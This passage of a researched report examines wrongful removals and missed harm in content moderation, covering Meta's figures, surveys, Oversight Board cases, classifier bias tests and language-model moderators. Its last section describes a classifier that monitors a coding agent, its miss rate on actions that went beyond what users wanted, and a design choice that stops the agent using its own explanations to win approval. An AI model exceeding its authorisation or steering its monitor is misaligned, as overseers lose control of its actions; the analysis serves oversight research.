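Meta measures missed harm by prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025), published a few weeks after the change, claims no meaningful effect on prevalence so far. By the end of March, bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta put down to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more, and continued to rise:

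| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Higher again | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new reviewer training, which affected how samples were labelled |
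| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half, but Meta attributes only the rises in the first half of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes. The first of these rises was two or three additional views in every 10,000. If the effort caused the whole rise up to September, it added about 13 views in every 10,000. If Meta's explanation about labelling is right, much of that increase is not new harm, but the reassuring early figures were too low.

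Prevalence also leaves out content that Meta no longer forbids. SMEX argues that a stable figure under looser rules may therefore hide a rise in content that people would previously have called harmful. This objection is strongest for hate speech, where Meta rewrote the policy, and weaker for graphic violence.

Outside evidence suggests a larger loss in at least one area. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled. Particle's *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against US Lawmakers* says that the researchers used an AI classifier to find comments that would break Meta's rules, and that Meta disputes their conclusions.

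Classifier errors alone probably don't explain a fourfold rise. A classifier that wrongly flagged a constant share of harmless comments would add false alarms to both periods, making the increase look smaller unless the number of comments also jumped. Politics is a more serious confounder. The second period included the first months of a new presidency, when people may have been angrier at lawmakers, so some of the rise could have happened even under the old filter.

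Even so, the finding is compatible with Meta's prevalence figures. Comments about 100 politicians make up a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, so threats there could quadruple without visibly changing the average. The average therefore can't be used to judge whether things got worse for the people receiving the threats.

Meta seems to have avoided many wrongful removals with a small increase in average exposure to harmful content, even though it probably gave up several correct removals for each mistake it avoided. One likely reason is that many of the posts it stopped removing automatically had few viewers, or came down later after a user reported them. Another is that Meta kept scanning for the worst material.

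When a higher threshold loses three correct removals for each mistake it avoids, it is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal does more than three times as much harm as a missed violation. That may be true when the missed violation is a mild insult, but it is very unlikely when it is a death threat.

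## Surveys and case reviews: whose lawful posts are removed

Meta's figures for mistakes and missed harm are averages over all Facebook or Instagram users. A filter that is right about nine removals in ten overall could still be wrong about most of what it removes from one small group. Surveys can show which groups report the most removals, and case reviews can show how particular posts were removed. In both, the services mostly removed posts under their own rules rather than the law, so a removal counts as wrongful here if the post broke none of those rules.

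### Who reports removals

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, report two surveys of American adults from autumn 2020. For the first, they recruited 909 people through Prolific, a company that runs a paid survey panel. They deliberately sought out ethnic minorities, LGBTQ people and conservatives, so the overall figures are not national estimates. The survey asked whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down the respondent's content or account "for reasons you disagreed with". Overall, 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account:

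| Group | Respondents | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 151 | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | – | 26% | 10% |
| Very liberal | 261 | 30% | 7% |
| Liberal | 289 | 30% | 13% |
| Moderate | 204 | 25% | 10% |
| Conservative | 126 | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 29 | 34% | 14% |
| Black | 250 | – | 16% |
| White | 535 | – | 10% |

The researchers then adjusted for age, income, education and the other traits they had recorded. Transgender respondents' odds of losing content were 3.2 times those of everyone else, and their odds of losing an account were 4 times as high. Black respondents' odds of losing an account were 2.5 times those of white respondents. Their odds of losing content were 1.4 times as high, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the paper's summary that Black people lost both more often is slightly too broad.

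The result for conservatives is well supported for account removals but weakly supported for content removals. Moderates, the comparison group, reported the fewest content removals of any political group, and the gap between conservatives and liberals is only four points. Haimson and colleagues also recruited additional conservatives partly because early data had suggested a difference. Adding respondents after seeing a promising result makes a chance difference more likely to pass a significance test.

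### What the removed posts contained

The second survey asked people who had lost content or an account to describe what happened. The researchers analysed 207 responses, from 70 conservatives, 66 transgender people and 100 Black people. Some respondents belonged to more than one group. Most came through the panel companies Prolific or Qualtrics, and 12 came through social media and personal contacts.

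Two of the researchers read every response and labelled the kinds of content it mentioned. Where a description was detailed enough, they compared it with the site's published rules. They also recognised a grey area, where the rules or their application did not clearly settle the matter. These are some of the labels, with the number of people in each group who received them:

| What the respondent described | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
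|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Hate speech | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Content removed as adult despite following the rules | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Racial justice or racism | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black people mostly lost posts that followed the rules or fell in a grey area. One transgender respondent lost a shirtless selfie on Tumblr, taken with their chest taped, which they said the site allowed. Another lost videos of cats playing with feathers, which the site classed as sexual. Several Black respondents said Facebook treated posts about racism as hate speech because the posts mentioned white people.

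The counts support a narrower conclusion. The first three labels cover at most 31 of the 70 conservatives. The labels for content that followed the rules cover at most 17 of the 66 transgender respondents, including three whose posts a site had wrongly classed as violent. Equal numbers of Black respondents described adult content that broke the rules and posts about racism. The survey does show that conservatives were much more likely than the other two groups to have had false information removed, and that transgender people were more likely to have lost harmless material that a site mistook for pornography.

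Even these labels depend on self-report, because the researchers never saw the posts. A respondent who knows the rules can make a post sound permitted, while a blunter description of the same post may make it seem to break them. The paper's examples of misinformation include a post stating that 2% of children would catch COVID-19 when they returned to school. Whether that broke a rule would depend on its exact wording and the site's policy that month.

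The grey area also involves a judgement about what the rules should be. One respondent lost a post saying "Men are trash", which referred to a sexual assault. Haimson and colleagues argue that criticising a dominant group differs from criticising a marginalised one because the two groups differ in power. But if a site forbids insults against either sex, removing the post was correct under its rules, even if the rule is unfair.

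The researchers disclose that they are all politically liberal and say they tried to label responses without regard to the respondent's politics. That is hard when a response includes a complaint of bias against conservatives. A stronger test would give the original posts to labellers of varied politics who didn't know who wrote them.

### What the surveys can't separate

The survey counts people who lost at least one post, not the share of posts removed, so it can't provide a false positive rate. People who post more are more likely to lose at least one. Suppose a site removes 1% of each user's posts for reasons the user disagrees with. Someone who posts 30 times a year has a 26% chance of losing at least one, and someone who posts 60 times has a 45% chance. If transgender respondents posted twice as often as cisgender ones, that alone could produce almost exactly the gap in the survey.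 The researchers did not adjust for how often people posted.

The survey also cannot show which removals were automated. Of the 200 people in the second survey who had lost content, 68% thought the platform had removed it, 23% blamed a user acting as a moderator, and 14% weren't sure. Even those who correctly blamed the platform could rarely know whether a program or an employee had made the decision.

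Haimson and colleagues cite one finding about software. In 2019, Facebook's own researchers found that a proposed system for Instagram would automatically disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. The company reportedly stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. This finding is better evidence about automation than any survey answer, but it doesn't show whether the system would wrongly disable Black users' accounts more often.

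### A classifier that missed an exception

Case reviews can identify causes because the reviewers can question the company. The Oversight Board chooses cases that it thinks raise wider problems, so its cases are a poor guide to how common each problem is.

In October 2020, an Instagram nudity classifier removed a woman's health post in Brazil. The image contained eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of them with visible nipples, under a Portuguese title. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* found that no human had been involved in detecting or removing the post. Facebook's rules, which also applied on Instagram, expressly allowed such images for breast cancer awareness. The software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" on the image.

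The classifier therefore caused the mistake, although Instagram's shorter guidelines made matters worse for the user by not mentioning the exception. The user appealed, but Facebook noticed the mistake only after the Board took the case. The company then asked the Board to drop the case because the post was back up, and argued that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine had removed it. The Board replied that removal by software without adequate human oversight leads to more mistakes.

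Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the company improved Instagram's detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed. Meta doesn't say how many the reviewers left up. If they left up half, the old system would have wrongly removed about 1,250 posts in those 30 days because of a single gap in one classifier.

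For these posts, Meta replaced the classifier's veto with a referral to a person. But according to the Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), Meta declined to guarantee that users could appeal to a human when software removed their post for nudity.

### Reviewers who looked too many times

Human reviewers, not software, removed two photographs of a transgender and non-binary American couple from Instagram. Both showed bare chests with the nipples covered by tape or hands, and the captions asked for donations towards one partner's chest surgery. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) reconstructs what happened to each:

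- An automated system judged the first photograph unlikely to break the rules. Three users then reported it, and human reviewers found no violation. After a fourth report, another reviewer removed it.
- Automated systems flagged the second photograph twice, and a reviewer cleared it both times. Meta closed two user reports without a human review. The software then flagged it a third time, and a reviewer removed it.

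The reviewers removed both posts for sexual solicitation, not nudity. Meta's public rule covered offers of sex, but under its internal guidance a link to a payment site counted as an offer and a covered female breast counted as a suggestive pose. The Board accepted that the fundraising link technically met the first condition, but found that the photographs did not meet the second, because neither partner identifies as a woman and the images weren't sexually suggestive. Other reviewers rejected the couple's appeals, and Meta admitted its mistake only after the Board took the cases. The immediate cause was human error under a badly written internal rule, but user reports and classifiers kept sending the posts to new reviewers.

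The repetition matters because a post could be reviewed again after a finding of "no violation" but was removed after a single finding of a violation. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a violation in a harmless post, and the reviews are independent, four reviews will remove the post 19% of the time and ten will remove it 40% of the time. The real increase is smaller because reviewers with the same faulty guidance will share some mistakes. But people who are often reported will still lose more harmless posts, even if every reviewer treats every group alike. An AI evaluator that checks the same work repeatedly, with a veto each time, would create the same problem.

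The Board also cites two figures as evidence of a wider pattern. In the second quarter of 2022, Instagram restored 21% of the nudity removals that users appealed, though this figure has the usual selection bias of appeal records. A study by Witt, Suzor and Huggins found that up to 22% of removed images of women's bodies were apparent false positives. This is better evidence because the study looked at removed images whether or not users had appealed, but 22% is an upper figure.

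*Misgendered During Moderation* (Mayworm, Albert and Haimson, 2024), a separate analysis of the case, examined 83 of the public comments sent to the Board. The commenters overwhelmingly thought that Meta's nudity rules left out transgender people, but disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted clearer rules, and others wanted Meta to stop treating male and female chests differently. People who write to the Board have usually had a bad experience, so their comments are useful for explaining wrongful removals but a poor guide to how often they happen.

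### A rule that worked as written

Meta keeps a secret list of people and organisations it considers dangerous. When a post used "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", for someone on that list, Meta treated it as praise, without its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta believed that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other on its services. Better software or reviewers would have done little to prevent these removals, because the rule itself required them.

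People also use the word "shaheed" for soldiers, accident victims and those killed by terrorists, and it is a given name. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an opinion from March 2024, gives the example of a resident who complains about the state of a road named after a listed person. Meta's rule required the company to remove that post. Classifiers and human reviewers both enforced the rule, but the rule itself was the main cause of such removals. It also encouraged hurried reviewers to remove posts that used the word for someone who wasn't on the list.

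Meta's precision figures would not include most of this harm, because labellers applying its rules would mark the removal of the road complaint as correct. The post was lawful and harmless, but taking it down wasn't over-removal in the strict sense.

The Board also warned that good average results can hide poor results for a subcategory, because Meta tested accuracy across a whole policy area. Suppose that 500 of every 10,000 removals are in one dialect and half of those are wrong, while 93% of the rest are right. Overall precision would still be about 91%, the figure Meta reported for Facebook in 2026.

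After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, researchers working for the Board examined more than 12,000 public posts containing the word and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. But the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up. If Meta was removing most posts that supported Hamas, the researchers would have found few of them. The result shows how people ordinarily use the word, but not what share of the removed posts was harmless.

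The Board recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or included a signal of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a mention of a listed attack. Some members in the minority thought a complete ban was justified because terrorists use the word to glorify killers, and others preferred caution because nobody had good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* reports early results that support the majority: the narrower rule caught the most potentially harmful posts. If later results agree, the blanket ban was removing many harmless posts while adding little safety.

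### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

All these causes were present during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to review its conduct, and BSR had access to internal data, staff and individual cases. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed content and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew, but had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew.

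Meta's rules were one reason for the wrongful removals. Its list of dangerous organisations drew on American terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. The list included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the rules had no exception for praising something a listed group did as a government. Violations also carried unusually heavy penalties, so a mistaken removal under these rules did more damage than a mistaken removal for ordinary abuse.

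Software contributed because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR thought the Arabic one was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because it was trained on decisions by reviewers who didn't understand that dialect well. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke other Arabic dialects. On peak days there were up to ten times as many cases as usual, and there weren't enough reviewers in either language.

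One of the worst mistakes began when a worker in Meta's outsourced services copied terms from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a blocklist. Meta's software then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. The software matched the hashtag correctly, but the blocklist entry was wrong, as happens when Content ID matches an upload to a false reference file.

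BSR found no intentional bias, but it did find several instances of unintentional bias, where neutral policies affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers more. Human Rights Watch (2022) and other groups welcomed the review in a joint statement but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "deliberate". The causes BSR identified are enough to produce unequal treatment without hostile intent, though a review based largely on interviews and company data could miss unrecorded intent.

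More importantly, BSR had no figures on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted more violating material per person, Meta would remove more of their posts, and even a filter that was equally precise in both languages would make more mistakes per Arabic speaker. BSR therefore couldn't say what the right removal rates would have been, or how much of the gap was due to worse accuracy.

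In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported fully implementing 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, including four already complete in September 2022. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts first to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change. It has also dropped plans to explain penalties to users in more detail and to measure hate speech separately for each group it targets, which would have made later audits easier.

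### What wrongful removals cost people

The clearest financial loss is in the case of the bare-chested couple, who were raising money for surgery because they had trouble getting insurance to pay for it. Other people told the Board that Meta had banned their accounts for linking to payment or fundraising sites. Haimson and colleagues also cite research on sex workers who lost substantial income because of frequent removals. None of this shows how much money people typically lose.

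Loss of contact comes up more often. Transgender people use social media to find medical information and people in their situation, which may be hard to do locally. One respondent announced on Facebook that he was transgender, and the post was removed within an hour. Some Black activists keep spare accounts and a system for telling one another who has been suspended. During the fighting in May 2021, WhatsApp mistakenly disabled the accounts of journalists and academics when it acted against groups linked to terrorist organisations.

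Restoring a post doesn't always undo the harm of removing it. Instagram restored the breast cancer post in December, after the October awareness campaign had ended. In the May 2021 cases, users who successfully appealed a mistaken removal also had the penalty lifted, but it remained in place for those who didn't appeal. Such penalties could make an account harder to find or its posts less visible, and Meta didn't tell users when it had reduced their visibility.

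People also change what they say, as creators do when they fear the consequences of contesting a copyright claim. ACON, an Australian HIV education organisation, told the Board that it chose wording to avoid removal rather than to best reach its audience. Nine of the twelve sexual health organisations interviewed by the researcher Joanna Williams said Meta's moderation had harmed their work. The Board also feared that news organisations would avoid reporting on listed groups, because they could lose their page after a few severe penalties. These accounts come from people with a reason to complain, but asking people is one of the few ways to detect self-censorship, because it leaves no removed post for an auditor to sample.

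## Controlled tests: which harmless wording classifiers flag

Researchers can run a classifier themselves to test whether a group loses more posts because filters misjudge the way its members write, which surveys can't show. They give it equally harmless texts that differ only in dialect or in the group mentioned, and compare how often it flags each version. Tests on real posts are less controlled, because the posts differ in other ways and people must first decide which ones are harmless. In both kinds of test, testers or annotators judge what counts as "harmless", but they don't establish whether a text breaks the law or a service's rules.

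### Identity terms and dialect

Researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, noticed that their toxicity classifier gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled as toxic if they were rude or unreasonable enough to drive people away. To measure the problem, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, made 77,000 examples by inserting a wide range of identity terms into sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a [term] person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all [term]"). False positive rates varied widely between terms, and because every term appeared in the same sentences, the differences had to come from the terms themselves.

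Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a gap even where nobody mentioned a group. They studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, using two sets of tweets that other researchers had collected and paid workers had labelled. A separate program estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. They trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors on tweets held back for testing:

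| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1: non-offensive tweets called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Classifier 1: offensive or hateful tweets called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Classifier 1: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Classifier 2: non-abusive tweets called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Classifier 1 was more accurate on African American English tweets even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive ones. It could reach that accuracy only if at least 87% of the African American English tweets were labeled "offensive", and a program can score well on such a set by calling almost everything offensive. The 46.3% isn't quite the share of harmless tweets flagged, because "non-offensive" here includes some tweets given the more serious label of hate speech.

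The pattern extends beyond these two sets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data, and every classifier flagged African American English at substantially higher rates.

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attribute this to "mock impoliteness", playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange and that help them cope with hostility.

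This is weaker evidence than the template test, because the two groups weren't writing about the same things. A white nationalist can also make a racist argument politely, so a low rudeness score may be correct. The study does show that a service using such scores to find hate could remove jokes between friends and leave the racist argument up.

### How a harmless word becomes a warning sign

Dixon and colleagues traced their classifier's mistakes to its training examples. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counts 868 comments containing the word in the data that Dixon and colleagues published, and 57.4% of those were toxic. By comparison, 9.6% of the comments in their general test set were toxic.

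A program given only the word "gay" would therefore be right more often than not if it called the comment toxic. A neural network can also use the rest of the sentence, but training adjusts it only as far as its mistakes on the examples require. Only about 370 harmless comments contained the word, so the network had few examples from which to learn the difference between an insult and a self-description. Treating the word as a sign of toxicity then fails on a forum where gay people talk about their lives, because nearly every use of it there is harmless.

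A 2021 test described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) fits this explanation. Four models wrongly flagged about 60–82% of harmless sentences that used a reclaimed slur, meaning one that its targets have adopted for themselves. The same models almost never flagged harmless swearing. Swearing for emphasis is common in ordinary text, so the models had probably seen many harmless examples of it.

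Wrong labels can produce the same result. Sap and colleagues paid workers to judge 1,351 tweets, and collected five judgements per tweet in each version of the task. When workers saw only the text, they judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the labels depended on what the workers knew, and annotators for most training sets see only the text.

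As with Meta's precision figures, mistakes that the classifier shares with its annotators go uncounted, so the 46.3% could be too low.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms to the training data. This reduced the variation in false positive rates between terms by 29%, with almost no change in performance on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the terms.

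More training examples won't help if annotators mislabel them in the same way. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov instead trained a classifier to detect toxic language while discouraging it from relying on signs of dialect. They report substantially fewer false positives on African American English with little loss of performance. An AI evaluator could need similar treatment if, for example, the word "exploit" appeared mostly in its training examples of malicious code.

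### Two groups under one threshold

A surface feature can cause unequal treatment even when two groups break the rules equally often. Suppose that groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. The classifier has learned to treat B's dialect as a warning sign, which raises the score of nearly all B's posts by 0.2:

| Score | A: harmless | A: rule-breaking | B: harmless | B: rule-breaking |
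|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 630 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 180 | 10 | 630 | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 72 | 20 | 180 | 10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 18 | 40 | 72 | 20 |
| 0.8 and above | 0 | 30 | 18 | 70 |

If the service removes everything that scores 0.6 or more, it wrongly removes 18 of A's 900 harmless posts, or 2%, and 90 of B's, or 10%. It also catches 90 of B's rule-breaking posts, compared with 70 of A's. The same shift appears in Sap and colleagues' results, where the classifier missed fewer offending tweets in African American English.

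Raising the threshold to 0.8 for group B alone would make the two groups' results identical. But the service would have to guess each author's dialect and openly judge the two dialects by different standards, which many people would consider unfair in itself. Removing the dialect's effect on the score avoids this but requires retraining.

The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. In the example it is 20 percentage points at 0.4, 8 points at 0.6 and 2 points at 0.8. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can drastically change a measurement of bias, and they propose measures that don't depend on one. Those measures are better for comparing classifiers, but whether a user's post is removed depends on the threshold the service has chosen.

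### Equal precision or equal error rates

Equal treatment is harder to define when the groups break the rules at different rates. Suppose that 10% of group C's posts and 20% of group D's break the rules, and that in both groups the filter catches 80% of the bad posts and wrongly removes 5% of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 posts, it makes 80 correct and 45 wrongful removals in group C, a precision of 64%. In group D it makes 160 correct and 40 wrongful removals, a precision of 80%. The filter's error rates are the same for both groups, but a removal in group C is almost twice as likely to be a mistake.

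The service could raise precision to 80% in group C by making only 20 wrongful removals there while still catching 80 bad posts. But that would reduce C's false positive rate to 2.2%, and harmless posts in group D would be more than twice as likely to come down. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows that the conflict is general. With base rate b, recall r and precision q, the false positive rate is

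f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − q) / q.

If recall (r) and precision (q) are the same for both groups but the share of bad posts (b) differs, the false positive rate (f) must differ too, unless the filter makes no wrongful removals or catches nothing. A service could equalise precision and the false positive rate by letting recall differ, but it would then protect people from one group's bad posts better than from the other's.

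Sap and colleagues judge their classifiers by false positive rates, which show a large gap. But when classifier 1 labelled text in African American English "offensive", the annotators had given it the same label at least 93% of the time. A company could truthfully cite that precision in its defence.

For wrongful rejections, the false positive rate is usually the better measure of fairness, because it measures the risk to people who follow the rules. Precision is more useful to a moderator deciding how far to trust a flag. Both measures, and the claim that base rates differ, depend on correct labels. If annotators wrongly mark harmless posts in a dialect as violations, its speakers will appear to break the rules more often, which will seem to justify the difference in removals.

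### Language models as moderators

Much of this evidence comes from older software. Perspective shuts down after 31 December 2026, and platforms are turning to language models that follow a written policy. Recent tests suggest that these models make fewer mistakes in English, but that their error rates still differ widely between languages and between groups.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, with five million queries. The services often treated group names such as "black" as signs of hate, as Jigsaw's classifier had done eight years earlier. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies that challenged hate, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They also missed hate expressed without slurs. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

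Sabadin and colleagues tested a conventional toxicity classifier and three newer language models built for moderation, in eleven languages. (They also tested a simple word list.) Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences. The harmless ones deliberately resembled hate, for example by quoting it in order to condemn it, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. These are the results for English and for the two languages in which the newer models were worst at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones:

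| System | Harmless flagged: English | Arabic | Hindi | Hate missed: English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 44% | 58% | 42% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 43% | 23% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 29% | 20% | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 69% | 57% | 1% | 16% | 40% |

In English, the large Qwen3Guard model made about half as many wrongful flags as the toxicity classifier and far fewer misses, so it was better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. Its rates of wrongful flags differed between languages by no more than chance would produce, but it missed hate seven times as often in Arabic as in English.

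The newer models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, which seems to reverse the usual pattern, but they also recognised little of the hate in Hindi. The test sentences were in Latin script, as much informal Hindi is online. An auditor who counted only wrongful flags would wrongly conclude that the models treated Hindi speakers best.

The researchers also emphasise that PolyGuard flagged harmless text more often in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. The second finding is solid, but their own test shows that the differences between languages in PolyGuard's wrongful flags were no larger than chance could produce. The newer models were also tested outside their intended use, which is screening requests to chatbots. All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, which sells moderation software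 based on the approach the paper recommends. They disclose this, tested no commercial product, and released their code and results.

Results were worse for reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems, and Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only two of the systems beat that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post. The systems agreed with the community least on the n-word, where almost all of them did worse than chance.

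The annotators had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A filter seldom has this information, and without it even a careful reader may be unable to tell affection from abuse. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

Written instructions did not reliably help. Definitions improved some models' results but worsened those of Llama 3 and another model, and the models' explanations repeated the wording of the definitions whichever answer they gave. Telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed lowered the average probability of a violation it assigned by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The instruction that reduced wrongful flags therefore also raised the risk of missing real abuse. Developers who add a sentence to an AI evaluator's instructions to correct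 it should test for both kinds of error afterwards.

None of these three studies repeats Sap and colleagues' comparison of dialects, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It had language models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair had the same intent, but one was in standard English and the other in African American English. The models showed more dialect bias when they saw both versions together. This suggests that the way material is presented to an evaluator can affect how fairly it treats a dialect, although the models were rating traits, not deciding what to remove.

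### From flagged sentences to removed posts

A controlled test can show a classifier's tendency, but it doesn't measure how many posts a platform removed because of it. The effect depends on how the platform uses the score. Dixon and colleagues describe a website that holds all comments for human review and uses the classifier to decide which to review first. Comments containing the word "gay" would then reach a moderator sooner, so the harmless ones would be published sooner than other people's comments.

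It also depends on how often people write the kind of text in the test. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 50% of posts with reclaimed slurs and 1% of other harmless posts. Someone who uses a reclaimed slur in one of every 50 harmless posts would have about 2% of them flagged, twice the rate of someone who never uses one, not 50 times. A difference of that size could contribute to the unequal removals people report in surveys, but the test alone can't show that it does. Moderators who check flagged posts may also correct some of the mistakes before the posts are removed.

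## Field data from AI systems that can already block

Companies that run AI classifiers on live traffic can count how often the classifiers block harmless requests or actions there, which a controlled test can't show. Most of the published rates come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They cover a classifier that checks the actions of its coding agent, a filter for questions about weapons, and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. For these rates, Anthropic decided what to measure and what counted as a mistake, as Meta did for its precision figures. Outsiders have also tested Fable 5.

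### How auto mode checks a coding agent

Claude Code is an agent that writes software and can run commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, fixed rules approve the safest actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks all other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

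The classifier is a language model that works in up to two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows go ahead, but if it decides to block, it examines the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision. This resembles YouTube's normal review process, except that a model does both the first check and the review.

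Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks. The rate of missed dangerous actions is much less certain, because the 17% figure represents only nine of 52 actions, and a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

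The 0.4% comes from a much larger sample, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined that the actions were harmless. It also doesn't say whether the 10,000 include actions that the fixed rules would have approved anyway. If they do, the classifier blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it judges.

The value of the second stage depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over a million actions the second stage would prevent about 81,000 wrongful blocks and let through about 104 more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 wrongful blocks avoided. It would do more good than harm unless a missed dangerous action was over 780 times as harmful as a wrongful block. Deleting a company's production database may well be that harmful, but deleting a scratch file is not.

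Even with both stages, the classifier in this example would make about 4,000 wrongful blocks and 830 correct ones, a precision of 17%.

Some disagreements about blocks are about what the user authorised. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The rules require a block because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user who meant the shared ones would call that block a mistake.

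The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get something approved. With this limited input, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search result from one it made up.

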